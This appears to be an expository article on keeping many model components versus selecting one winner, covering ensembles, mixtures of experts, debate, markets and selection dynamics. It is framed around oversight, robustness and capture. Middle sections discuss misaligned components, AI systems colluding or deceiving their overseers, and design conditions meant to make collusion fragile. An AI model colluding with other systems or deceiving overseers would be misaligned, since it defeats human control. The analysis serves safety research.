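# Keeping many components or selecting one winner in learning systems: oversight, robustness and capture

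## Keeping many parts or choosing one: the basic ideas

Different training data, starting points and methods produce different models, so the builders of a machine learning system usually have more models than they need. They can keep several and combine their outputs, or compare them and choose one to make every decision. Builders mostly base this choice on accuracy and cost, but it also affects how well people can supervise the system, what happens when one part goes wrong, and how much of the system an intruder has to control to take it over.

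A bank might have five models, each of which uses a loan application to estimate the chance that the applicant will repay. For one applicant, the estimates are 90, 80, 70, 60 and 20%. If the bank averages them, it gets 64%, and all five models stay in use for later applicants. If it instead tests the models on past loans, finds that the fifth has the best record and switches the other four off, the estimate for this applicant is 20%. Neither estimate is obviously right, because the fifth model may have picked up something that the others missed, or it may have a fault that the past loans did not expose.

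Each of the five models is a component, or member, which means a part that an observer can identify and that influences the output. A component's influence weight is its share in deciding the output, and the weights sum to 1. The averaging bank gives every model a weight of 0.2, while the selecting bank gives one model a weight of 1 and the others 0. The aggregator is whatever turns the components' outputs into a single output. In the averaging bank it is a plain average, but an aggregator can also be a vote, a router, a price, a judge or a summarising model.

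Persistent pluralism is a design in which several components keep a non-negligible influence however long learning goes on. Winner-take-all selection moves all influence to one component or solution. Suppose the averaging bank revises its weights every month based on each model's record. If the weights settle at 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the system stays plural. If each revision shifts a little more weight to the leader until the others have none, the process was winner-take-all from the start, even though it looked like persistent pluralism for the first few months.

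### Plural designs

An ensemble is a group of models whose outputs the system combines by averaging, voting or a similar rule. According to the encyclopedia article *Ensemble learning*, the usual reason for building one is that models with equal test scores can still differ on new cases, so picking one at random risks picking a poor one, and averaging lowers that risk. An ensemble also lets the system abstain, or give no output, when its components do not agree enough. The bank could send an application to a loan officer whenever fewer than four of the five models agree.

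*Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sorts ensembles of language models by when they combine the models' work. This can happen after the models have written full answers, or during the writing, when the system averages their predictions for the next piece of text and feeds the result back to all of them. It can also happen before any model answers, when a router reads the question and sends it to the model that seems best suited. Routing fits the definition of an ensemble a little less well, because one model has all the influence on any given question. Across a thousand questions, though, several models may each decide a few hundred. An influence weight therefore needs a stated scope, either a single input or a long run of them, because a system can select one winner on every input and still rely on many models over the run. The paper distinguishes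 ensembles from model merging, which blends the internal parameters of several models into one new model and leaves no separate members to inspect or remove.

In a mixture of experts the components sit inside one network. A router, or gating network, sends each input to a few of many sub-networks, the experts, and adds up their outputs. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, write the result for an input x as

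y = Σ G(x)ᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and G(x)ᵢ is the weight that the router gives it. The router scores every expert, keeps the few highest scores, sets the other weights to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. The network computes only the experts with a weight above zero, so it can grow very large without a matching growth in the cost of each answer. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, traces the arrangement to work by Jacobs and colleagues in 1991, in which all the experts usually took part in every answer.

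The word "expert" overstates how specialized these components are. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) reports that in Mixtral, an openly available model with eight experts in each layer, the choice of expert often follows syntax more than subject matter. The experts therefore probably don't divide into subjects such as chemistry and law. They also don't have separate goals. Shazeer and colleagues trained the router and experts together on one objective, and had to add a correction because the router otherwise drifted towards the same few experts.

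In a machine learning market, the components are traders that bet on the possible answers, and the resulting price is the system's output. Storkey (2011), in *Machine Learning Markets*, showed that such a market can reproduce older ways of combining models, including mixtures of experts, if the designer chooses suitable utility functions, which define how much each trader values a gain or a loss. A trader's influence comes from its money. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), ten language-model traders started with $100 each and carried their winnings and losses over through fifty questions. A trader bet only when its confidence in an answer exceeded the current price, and it staked a larger share of its wealth when the gap was wider. Accurate traders thus gained money and more influence over later prices.

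Debate sets components against each other in front of a judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a version in which two agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali; Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time; Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge only has to settle the point where the argument stops, rather than compare every possible destination. The proposal depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues state openly and treat as an empirical question. Researchers also use "debate" for a looser procedure in which several models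 exchange arguments to reach a joint answer, as Begin and colleagues do.

### Selecting a winner

The simplest winner-take-all process is picking the best model. Wolpert (1992), in *Stacked Generalization*, used the phrase "winner-takes-all" for cross-validation, a standard way of doing this. The bank would hide one past loan, train each candidate on the rest, have each predict the hidden case, and repeat this for every loan in the file. It would then keep the candidate with the smallest average error. Wolpert's alternative feeds the candidates' predictions to a further model, which learns from the same hidden cases how to combine them. Picking a winner is the special case in which the combining rule can only put all the weight on one candidate. Wolpert recommended combining for almost any real problem but offered no guarantee, and noted that a single model will sometimes do better.

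Training one network on one objective is a less visible kind of selection. A great many settings of a network's parameters would fit the training data about equally well. Training starts from one setting, usually a random one, adjusts it step by step to improve a single score, and stops at one solution, so the others never exist as separate models. The bank that picked its fifth model can still compare it with the other four, which are in storage, but a bank that trained a single network would have to train another to make a comparison.

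### Levels of pluralism

Pluralism can exist inside a network, among the models in one system, or among the suppliers of those models. A system may be plural at one level and single at another. The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a language model that activates 16 of its 896 routed experts for each token (a word or a piece of one). Moonshot AI supplies the whole network, so a bank that relied on this model alone would have hundreds of components inside the network but only one model and one supplier. If the bank instead bought five ordinary networks from five companies, it would have five models and five suppliers, but no pluralism inside any network. Supplier pluralism can also exist across a whole economy. Each bank in a country could run just one model, and the country would still have variety if the banks bought from different companies.

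Debate is harder to classify because its two roles can be played by one model. Irving and colleagues proposed training the agents by self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself, so one set of parameters could produce both sides of an argument. They also point out that after training the system can answer directly, without a debate. Only experiments can show whether the two roles provide any of the protection that two separately built models would.

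### How many members a group is worth

The number of components is not very informative if one of them dominates or if they all make the same mistakes. Each problem has its own measure, but both measures are called the "effective number", so they are easy to confuse.

The effective number by influence is 1/Σw², or one divided by the sum of the squared influence weights. Five models with weights of 0.2 each count as 5, and a single winner counts as 1. If the bank drops one model and gives the remaining four weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the squares add up to 0.52, so the four count as about 1.9 equally weighted models. Political scientists use the same formula to count the effective number of parties in a parliament.

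This figure doesn't show whether one member holds a majority of the weight. It is about 3 for a group of three members with weights of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3, and also for a group of nineteen in which one member has 0.55, three have 0.1 each and fifteen have 0.01 each. Under a weighted majority vote, no member of the first group can decide alone, but the largest member of the second always decides. The figure measures how evenly a system spreads influence, while who can determine the output also depends on the aggregator.

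The effective number by independence is N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of members and ρ is their error correlation, the degree to which they are wrong on the same cases. At ρ = 0 an error by one member gives no information about the others, and at ρ = 1 they all fail together. The formula comes from survey statistics, and *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives it. If every member's vote has the same variance v and every pair of votes has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the average vote is the sum of N terms of size v, one for each member, and N(N − 1) terms of size ρv, one for each ordered pair, divided by N². This equals v(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. The average of M independent votes has variance v/M, so setting the two variances equal and solving for M gives the formula.

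| Error correlation ρ | 5 members are worth | 10 members are worth | 100 members are worth | Limit, 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is the most important. As members join, the effective number rises towards 1/ρ but never exceeds it, so only a lower correlation ρ can raise that limit. Begin and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.7 among copies of one model. At that level, ten members are worth about 1.4 independent members, and a thousand are worth hardly more.

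Agreement between models' answers overstates agreement between their errors. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models judge the same software packages and found their answers worth about 1.6 independent evaluations. The calculation compared how much the number of "yes" votes varied from package to package with how much it would vary if the models voted independently. But the packages themselves differ, and five models that all recognise an obvious case will agree because they are right. A figure based only on the models' errors would probably be higher than 1.6.

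The effective number does not translate directly into accuracy either. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) treats a majority vote of correlated members as only approximately equal to a vote of the effective number of independent ones. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives a related limit on the error rate, using a model in which members' answers depend on correlated hidden scores. If each member is right 80% of the time and the hidden scores correlate at 0.5, its formula implies that even an infinite ensemble with the best possible combining rule errs in about 12% of cases. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that an average over pairs can also understate how often every member fails at once.

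The two effective numbers are special cases of one expression, 1/(ρ + (1 − ρ)Σw²), which the same variance argument gives for unequal weights. It reduces to the measure by influence when there is no correlation, and to the measure by independence when the weights are equal. The bank's four models, with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and a correlation of 0.7, have an effective number of about 1.2.

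### What a comparison has to measure

Oversight is the ability of a person or a trusted system to tell what a system is doing, judge whether it is acceptable, and correct it. To compare the two designs on oversight, we ask what an overseer can locate and check. For example, can an auditor at the bank trace a refused loan to a component, test whether that component was at fault, and remove or repair it with a predictable effect on later decisions? With five models, the auditor can examine five estimates and the rule for combining them, whereas a single model produces only one estimate and perhaps has no parts inside that the auditor can isolate. Experiments are relevant if they measure how often overseers find a fault that the experimenters planted, or how often a judge reaches the right answer.

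Robustness here concerns the harm done by one misaligned component, meaning one that pursues something other than what the system's users or designers want. A fair test has to count the chance of harm as well as its size. Suppose exactly one of the bank's five models is misaligned and the tests on past loans cannot detect it. If all five are equally likely to win, the bank that selects one model has a one-in-five chance of choosing the bad one, which then decides every loan. The bank that averages all five always includes the bad model, at a weight of one fifth. The bad model's average share of influence is the same in both cases, so any advantage must come from selection that does detect the fault, an aggregator that discounts outliers, or the fact that a small influence often leaves a decision unchanged. Experimenters can vary the number of bad components directly, as Begin and colleagues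 did when they ran their market with nine mixes of honest and malicious traders.

Capture means gaining lasting control of a system's output by controlling only part of the system. The main question is how few parts an attacker must control. When five models decide by simple majority vote, an attacker normally needs three of them. A single point of control is enough if one model holds more than half of the voting weight, if the attacker can reach the aggregator, or if one supplier can alter all five models with the same update. An owner may have this kind of control from the start, without breaking into anything.

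## Arguments for and against systems made of many parts

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, argued that advanced AI would be a growing collection of services, rejecting the common picture of one mind with its own goals. Each service would perform a task, and some would develop new services. Together they could eventually do whatever a superintelligent agent, one far more capable than any person, could do. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services". It rests on the idea that broad knowledge need not lead to broad action. For example, a translation system can use some knowledge of chemistry and history to translate better without doing anything besides translating.

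### Separate roles

Drexler's later "open agency" model arranges such services for large projects. Suppose a company wants to build a factory. Several generative models, which produce text or designs on request, each propose a plan. Other models look for flaws and compare the proposals, and people use this advice to choose a plan. Specialised agents then carry it out in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline. Separate monitoring systems report to the people in charge, who can revise the plan. Drexler notes that human organisations already work much like this (*AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, 2025).

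A single agent would form its plan internally, act on it and report on its own progress, so anyone who suspected the plan would have little to go on except the agent's account. In a system of many parts, a component that has to hand its plan to another must put it in a form that something else can read, and critics can reject a poorly explained plan. A bad component should also do less damage, because the system discards most proposals and acts in small steps. No single component has to be trustworthy, since a proposer with a hidden aim would need to get its plan past the critics, the people and the monitors.

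The system picks one plan for each task, but the losing proposers stay in use and compete for the next one, so it can keep many proposers over a long run. It offers little protection against its owner, because whoever sets the goals and chooses the plans controls the system. Drexler treats malicious use as a danger that would remain even if the AI behaved well.

The argument about oversight also depends on people being able to read what the components send each other. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler (2025) expects models to exchange vectors, the lists of numbers they compute with internally, instead of text. An auditor could then see which components were communicating, but would need further tools to interpret the messages.

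### Does one part contain the whole problem?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, answered the services proposal in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He argues that if none of the separate services has the general problem-solving ability that makes advanced AI powerful, the collection cannot do much that matters. If one of them does, its designers still face the whole problem of making a capable system pursue what they intend. Soares expects the hardest part of that problem to come when a system's abilities suddenly extend to new areas and its good behaviour does not, and dividing up the work does not prevent this. The post is framed as a reply to an imaginary Drexler, and Soares warns that it may misrepresent the real one.

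Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on CAIS*, had already made a similar objection as a matter of degree. More powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. This argument leaves open whether there is a middle range where services are strong enough to be useful together but weak enough to check.

Part of Soares's objection doesn't apply to the open agency model. Drexler stresses that the model divides roles rather than competence, and that a very capable AI model could fill any or all of the roles. The system can therefore be capable, but a model in any role might be able to deceive its overseers. Safety then depends on whether such models would expose each other or work together against the people they report to.

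### Would the components collude?

Drexler argues that designers can choose conditions under which collusion is fragile. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* sets out six pairs of conditions, along with design choices that engineers often have other reasons to make.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | Design choice that makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Few components have to take part | Many have to take part | Ask several systems for competing proposals |
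| A partial conspiracy is enough | One defector can ruin it | Use several critics, any of which can raise the alarm |
| Components have similar histories and aims | Their histories differ and their aims conflict | Give proposers and critics opposing objectives |
| Any component can contact any other | Information flows through a few channels | Connect only the components that need it |
| Components decide repeatedly and see each other's moves | Each decision stands alone | Use fixed models with no memory of earlier tasks |
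| All of them know that these conditions hold | They lack shared knowledge of their situation | Train each on information relevant to its own task |

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the third row. Suppose ten critics examine a dishonest plan and each has a 30% chance of exposing it. If they act independently, the plan gets past all ten with a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If all ten always behave alike, it gets through 70% of the time, just as it would with one critic. The overseer also has to act on a lone warning, since a single honest critic among ten would be outvoted under majority rule. But if any warning is enough to stop a plan, one bad critic can block every plan.

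The usual counterargument is that components much more capable than their overseers would find a way to cooperate whenever all of them stood to gain. They might not need to communicate, because each could predict the others' reasoning, then cooperate if it expected them to do the same. Even components with opposing goals might cooperate, since two systems that both seek control of the same resources may each do better with an even chance of getting them than if humans were certain to shut them both down.

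Drexler claims that some arrangements prevent collusion. This could be true even if many others fail, so a few examples of colluding systems would not refute it. No one has proved the opposite claim, that sufficiently capable systems will collude under every arrangement. However, an overseer needs to know that a particular arrangement works, and knowing that some arrangement does is little help.

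Diversity looks like the hardest of the six conditions to meet. According to *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), the 2019 report gave the impression that developers would train a separate model for each task, but they instead trained one large foundation model on general data and then adapted it cheaply to many tasks. A commenter on the article argued that copies of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, shared the same values and memories and had no internal factions, so they were closer to one entity than to an ecosystem. The author replied that the copies were not coordinating, that different prompts could give them somewhat different values, and that each provided a bounded service.

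That reply deals with deliberate collusion but not with shared faults. Copies that never coordinate can still all miss the same flaw in a plan, so an open agency with one model in every role would divide the labour but provide little of the protection. Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* cites the dominance of systems with several components as support for the approach. Their dominance shows that builders find them useful, but it is little evidence of how different the components are.

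### Cost and speed

Safety arguments for plural systems matter less if those systems cannot compete. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler makes an economic case for them. The computation needed to train a model grows with its number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. The best amount of data grows roughly in proportion to the parameters, so training computation rises with the square of model size. The computation needed to train one model of 500 billion parameters could instead train 100 models of 50 billion, with ten times as many parameters in total, or 10,000 models of 5 billion, with a hundred times as many. A large general model could act as the orchestrator, assigning work to each of the smaller, specialized models.

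These figures cover only computation, as Drexler acknowledges. Experts also have to choose the training data and test each specialist, and the orchestrator has to pass the right context from one to the next. The parameter totals probably overstate the gain as well, because every specialist has to learn the same language and general knowledge before it can learn its own subject. Developers can avoid this duplication by adapting a single foundation model, but the resulting specialists are likely to inherit its weaknesses, which would reduce the diversity that the safety argument depends on. Drexler also warns that the orchestrator could direct enormous resources while having few capabilities of its own.

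In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) propose a system in which "judge" models rate other models on qualities such as accuracy and legality, and routers use those ratings to choose a model. They cite FrugalGPT, which tries one model at a time until an answer scores above a threshold. It cut costs by a factor of up to 2.4 at similar quality. They also cite evidence that such a router is only as good as its judge, and concede that orchestration can add delay and that a few companies might come to dominate it. Six of the ten authors list an affiliation with Martian, a company with a commercial interest in routing.

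Savings of this kind come largely from giving easy questions to cheap models. The critics and monitors in Drexler's scheme raise the cost, because they add more models to the same piece of work. The savings from routing therefore don't show that cross-checking is affordable.

Better results might justify the extra components. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) draw on formal results about complex systems and research on organisations to argue that deep scientific breakthroughs should come more from diverse groups of AI agents than from single superintelligent ones. If they are right, systems made of many parts could have an advantage in discovery, whatever their disadvantages on routine work.

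Human oversight also takes time. According to Drexler, human participation in AI research can slow it, but people can set its objectives and monitor it without delaying each step. This applies best to basic research on algorithms and training methods, which need not affect the outside world directly. When a system acts in the world, monitoring that never delays it may catch a harmful step only after it has happened.

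Soares doubts that people working with divided systems will have enough time to prevent a catastrophe. On this view, unified systems will start to improve so quickly that they cause one first. Even a perfectly safe divided system could then fail to protect anyone.

### Coalitions and leaders

Ngo criticised the services model in 2019 and later began work on a theory of how many parts could make up one capable agent. Ngo distinguishes centralised from distributed agents by how much autonomy their parts have. A centralised agent is efficient because all its parts serve one set of goals, but anyone who deceives or takes over its leader gains control of the other parts too. A distributed agent is less efficient but more robust in unforeseen situations. If one part produces a clever, convoluted plan, another can object that such plans usually fail, even if it cannot find the mistake.

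A "coalitional agent" would combine the efficiency of a single agent with the robustness of a system of many parts. In the standard theory of rational choice, agents that form a coalition become a single agent that maximises a weighted average of their goals. Ngo objects that members can gain by lying about what they value, and that a member who ends up with nothing has a strong incentive to break the agreement. A coalition therefore needs rules that reward honesty, as when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a slice.

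Ngo suggests different rules for deciding on predictions, plans and values. Members would settle predictions in a betting market. They would bid at auction for the right to carry out a plan, because a plan requires control over many actions at once, and the winner would collect whatever reward the plan earned. A member who bid more than the plan was worth would lose money, which discourages exaggeration. Members would vote on values, because events cannot show which values are correct. One possible method picks each member's favourite option with a probability equal to that member's share of the vote, so that a minority keeps some influence. Ngo calls the work vague and tentative, and robustness, the property meant to justify it, has no formal definition yet.

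Such a coalition might not last, because its members could choose a leader, perhaps by lot, and become a centralised agent. Ngo answers that drawing lots is a poor bargain, but this depends on how the members value their shares. Suppose two members divide a cake, and each values a share at the square root of its size. An even split is worth about 0.71 to each, while a coin toss for the whole cake is worth 0.5 on average. If value is instead proportional to the share, both options are worth 0.5, and this reason to avoid a leader disappears.

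Ngo accepts that coalitions can collapse, as countries sometimes fall into dictatorship, but argues that countries that do tend to lose out to those that don't. The comparison may not carry over to AI, because dictators have usually depended on the work and cooperation of the people they rule, while the leader of an AI coalition might not need the other members. Even if plural coalitions win in the long run, that would do little to help the users of one that had already collapsed.

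### What evidence could test these claims

Experimenters can test the claim about oversight by planting the same fault in a divided system and a unified one of similar ability, then giving reviewers equal time with each. Drexler's case is stronger if reviewers find the fault more often in the divided system, and weaker if they approve clearly written plans that still contain it.

If collusion is fragile, it should become rarer as designers add components, vary their origins or restrict their communication. If it instead becomes more common as models improve, with the design held fixed, that would support the counterargument. Weak models' failure to collude would be little evidence that much stronger ones would fail too.

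To test Soares's dilemma, researchers could replace the components one at a time and see whether the system's ability depends on a single one. They could then put a misaligned model in that component's place and measure how much harm gets past the others. A group of modest components that matched a unified agent on long, varied projects would count against both Soares's dilemma and Ngo's 2019 objection. That comparison should give both systems the same total budget, including critics and people's time.

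Whether coalitions collapse can be tested by tracking influence weights over long runs. An effective number by influence that keeps falling towards 1 would support the critics, and one that levels off well above 1 would support Ngo. Whether bargaining agents would settle on markets, auctions and votes in the first place has to be worked out mainly through mathematics. For now, the best evidence on Soares's prediction about unified systems is how quickly each kind of system is improving.

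## When repeated selection leaves one survivor

Many systems with several components revise the influence weights after every round, so that members that did well have more say in the next one. They often do this by multiplication. The system multiplies each weight by a measure of the member's latest success, then divides the results by their total so that the weights sum to 1 again:

w′ᵢ = wᵢfᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼfⱼ

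Here wᵢ is the weight of member i before the round, fᵢ is its success in that round, and w′ᵢ is its new weight. Statisticians, biologists, economists and computer scientists all use this rule, and in each field it tends to leave one member with nearly all the weight.

### One rule in four settings

In Bayesian updating, the members are hypotheses, and each weight is the probability that a hypothesis is true. A hypothesis's success in a round is the probability it gave to what then happened. Suppose that 70% of a bank's borrowers repay their loans, and that the bank has two simple models. Model A gives every borrower a 0.7 chance of repaying, and model B gives every borrower 0.6. Both start with a weight of 0.5. If the first borrower repays, the products of weight and success are 0.35 and 0.30, so the new weights are about 0.54 and 0.46. If the first borrower defaults instead, the models gave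 that outcome 0.3 and 0.4, so the weights become about 0.43 and 0.57, and model B is favoured even though it is less accurate.

The replicator equation describes natural selection in a large population. The members are types of organism, a weight is a type's share of the population, and success is fitness, the average number of offspring. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) showed that Bayes's rule has the same form as this equation. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (Harper, 2010) matched the two term by term and noted that a type's fitness can depend on how common each type is, whereas the probability a hypothesis gives to an outcome does not depend on how many people believe the hypothesis.

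Traders' wealth in a betting market can follow the same rule. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) studies a market with one asset for each possible outcome, which pays 1 if that outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. The traders' total wealth is 1, so the price of each asset equals the total amount they bet on it. A trader that "bets its beliefs" divides its wealth among the assets in proportion to the probabilities it gives their outcomes, which maximises the expected growth rate of its wealth. When an outcome occurs, the market multiplies each trader's wealth by the probability the trader gave that outcome, divided by the price. This is exactly Bayes's rule, because the price is the wealth-weighted average of all the traders' probabilities for that outcome.

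Computer scientists use a more general version, called exponential weights, to combine predictions (Robinson and Herbster, 2021, *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory*). Success is e^(−η × loss), where the loss measures the member's error and η sets how strongly the weights respond to it. If η is 1 and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the member gave to the outcome, the result is again Bayes's rule.

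| Setting | Members | Weight | Success in a round | What the total is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating | Hypotheses | Probability of being true | Probability given to the outcome | Average probability of the outcome |
| Replicator equation | Types of organism | Share of the population | Fitness | Average fitness |
| Betting market | Traders | Share of wealth | Fraction of wealth bet on the outcome | Price |
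| Exponential weights | Predictors | Influence on the prediction | e^(−η × loss) | Weighted average of these values |

Auction-based learning systems, in which components bid for the right to act, also let earnings decide which components keep influence.

### Why one weight takes over

The total in the update rule is the same for every member, so it cancels when we divide one weight by another. Each round multiplies the ratio w₁/w₂ by f₁/f₂. Taking logarithms turns this repeated multiplication into a sum of log(f₁/f₂) terms, and over many rounds the sum grows in proportion to their average.

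For forecasters facing a fixed set of true probabilities, relative entropy gives that average. The relative entropy of a forecast a from the true probabilities q is

I(a) = Σₛ qₛ ln(qₛ/aₛ)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes s. It is 0 for a perfect forecast and positive for any other. If one member always forecasts a and another always forecasts b, then after T rounds

(1/T) ln(w₁/w₂) → I(b) − I(a)

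as T grows. Easley and colleagues derive this limit for traders' wealth and give the same formula for Bayesian probabilities.

Model A is exactly right, so its relative entropy is 0. Model B's is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4), or about 0.0216 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). That gap is small for one borrower, but after 200 borrowers the expected log ratio is 4.32. This corresponds to a lead of about 75 to 1 for model A, at which the effective number by influence is 1.03. After 500 borrowers, the expected log ratio corresponds to a lead of about 49,000 to 1.

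Luck can delay this. The chance that B is still ahead is about 7% after 200 borrowers and under 1% after 500. Making B more accurate would also only delay it. If B gave every borrower a probability of 0.65, halving its error, the gap would fall to 0.0056 nats a round, and B would take nearly four times as long to lose its weight.

### When no candidate is right

The limit depends only on which member has the lower relative entropy, so one can win even when all of them are wrong. Suppose the bank replaces A with model C, which gives every borrower 0.8. The relative entropies are now 0.0282 for C and 0.0216 for B. B wins, and after 1,000 borrowers the expected log ratio corresponds to about 700 to 1. Yet an equal blend of B and C would give every borrower 0.7, the true figure.

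Shalizi explains that a blend can do better because its error equals the average error of its members minus a term that measures how much their predictions differ. Here the members of an equal blend have an average error of 0.0249 nats, and the differences between their predictions cancel all of it. The update rule gradually removes this benefit. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) shows that weighting by Bayes's rule keeps the total loss within a constant of the best single member's, but never below it.

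Bayesian model averaging, a standard statistical method, weights whole models by Bayes's rule and so has this problem. Stacking, Wolpert's method of combining models, avoids it by scoring the blend instead of each model alone. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, extended stacking from single-number predictions to full probability distributions. Their method chooses the weights that maximise

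Σᵢ ln Σₖ wₖ pₖ(yᵢ)

where pₖ(yᵢ) is the probability that model k gives to case i after learning from all the other cases. With enough borrowers, this rule would give B and C nearly equal weights.

In one test by Yao and colleagues, the data came from a bell curve centred on 3.4, and the eight candidate models were bell curves of the same width centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. Model averaging shifted its weight towards the candidate centred on 3. Stacking kept a combination of candidates and predicted better, except in extremely small samples. The researchers then added copies of the candidate centred on 4, keeping the sample at 15 observations. Each copy brought its own starting weight, so averaging shifted towards that candidate and predicted worse. Stacking hardly changed. Anyone who can add copies of a model can therefore increase its influence under model averaging.

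Stacking keeps several models only when a mixture of them predicts better than any one alone. In another test, where one candidate did contain the truth, stacking also put all its weight on that candidate once it had enough data.

Bhide, Gupta and colleagues compared the two methods in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026), using models written by a language model. The three tasks were to predict the yearly losses that American counties should expect from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires. For each task, the language model wrote 250 candidate statistical programs from a text description. The researchers used 20 counties to fit the models and 10 to test them.

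| Task | Largest weight under averaging | Main weights under stacking | Test score, averaging | Test score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759 and 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588 and 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666 and 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

Higher scores are better, but the differences are too small to favour either method. The stacked groups have an effective number by influence of only about 1.6 to 1.9. On hurricanes, the model that received all the weight under averaging received almost none under stacking, so an overwhelming weight is poor evidence that a model is much better than the alternatives. Ten test counties per task are too few to show whether the extra variety would help with unusual cases.

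### Market selection

Economists such as Milton Friedman used a similar argument to explain why traders might come to hold correct beliefs. According to the market selection hypothesis, traders who bet on wrong beliefs lose money to those with better ones, until only the better-informed affect prices. Lawrence Blume and David Easley analysed this idea in 2006, using a model in which traders live forever and can bet on every possible outcome (complete markets). *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality* (Bouchaud and Farmer, 2020) summarises their result: if one trader learns by Bayes's rule and gave the truth some probability at the start, every trader who survives ends up with correct beliefs.

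Under this result, several traders can survive only if they come to agree, which leaves little of the protection a plural system is supposed to give.

Survival can also depend on traits other than accuracy. *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses* (Muraviev, 2012) models traders who differ in their beliefs, patience, risk aversion and how much the general standard of living affects them. Only one survives in the long run. If the traders differ only in their beliefs about average growth, the most accurate one survives. But in a growing economy, lower effective risk aversion also helps a trader survive. A trader who wrongly treats a useful public signal as pure noise can also outlast one who trusts the signal too much. An AI system that lets components compete for money could likewise select for willingness to take risks as well as accuracy.

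### Why low regret is not enough

Computer scientists often judge a learner by its regret, which is its total loss minus the loss of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. A "no-regret" learner is one whose average regret per round falls to zero, even if its total regret keeps growing. Easley and colleagues prove that being a no-regret learner does not ensure survival in a market.

Their argument starts from the fact that, at any time, the log ratio of two traders' wealth equals the difference in the traders' regrets, plus a constant for their starting wealth. A trader therefore survives only if its regret stays within a fixed amount of every competitor's. Suppose one trader's regret stays constant while another's grows as ln T, where T is the number of rounds. After 1,000 rounds, the second trader's total regret is about 6.9, an average of only about 0.007 a round, but its wealth relative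 to the first trader's has fallen by a factor of about 1,000. Even if both regrets grow as a multiple of ln T, the trader with the larger multiple loses everything in the end.

A Bayesian learner with a finite list of possible models has constant expected regret if the true model is on the list. It therefore drives out any learner whose regret keeps growing, including standard no-regret methods. Two such Bayesians can share a market, because their regrets differ by at most a constant. Easley and colleagues simulated a market in which the true chance was 0.7. One learner considered 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the other considered those three and 0.5. Each gave its models equal starting probabilities, so the first put one third on the truth and the second put one quarter. If they start with equal wealth, the theory implies that they end up with about 57% and 43% of the money. Both still influence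 the market, but they end up making the same forecast.

If the true model is not on the list, the result reverses. The Bayesian settles on the closest wrong model, its regret grows in proportion to time, and any no-regret learner eventually takes its wealth. This can take a long time when the error is small. A Bayesian whose best model is off by ε survives for an expected time of order 1/ε² against a Bayesian that has the true model, and of order 1/ε³ against a learner whose regret grows as ln T.

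In a simulation of a million rounds, the true chance was again 0.7 and the Bayesian considered only 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. Its opponent, a no-regret learner, finished with almost all the wealth. But during the first 10,000 rounds, the Bayesian held at least half the wealth about half the time. The opponent's list included 0.7, so the result reflects the Bayesian's lack of the right model more than any general advantage of no-regret learning.

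Small errors in updating can be just as damaging. Easley and colleagues consider a Bayesian learner whose candidate models include the true one, but which randomly gives new evidence slightly too much or too little weight in each round. These errors average out to zero, yet the learner never settles on the true model and its regret grows in proportion to time. As a safeguard, Easley and colleagues propose a learner that follows Bayes's rule while simulating a no-regret method, and switches permanently to that method if Bayes's rule falls too far behind. This keeps expected regret constant when the candidates include the true model and limits it when they do not.

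All these results assume that wealth compounds. Easley and colleagues point out that when earnings add up from round to round instead, a slower learner can keep earning without facing extinction. A designer could therefore weaken selection by giving every component a fresh budget at regular intervals.

### Rarity and change

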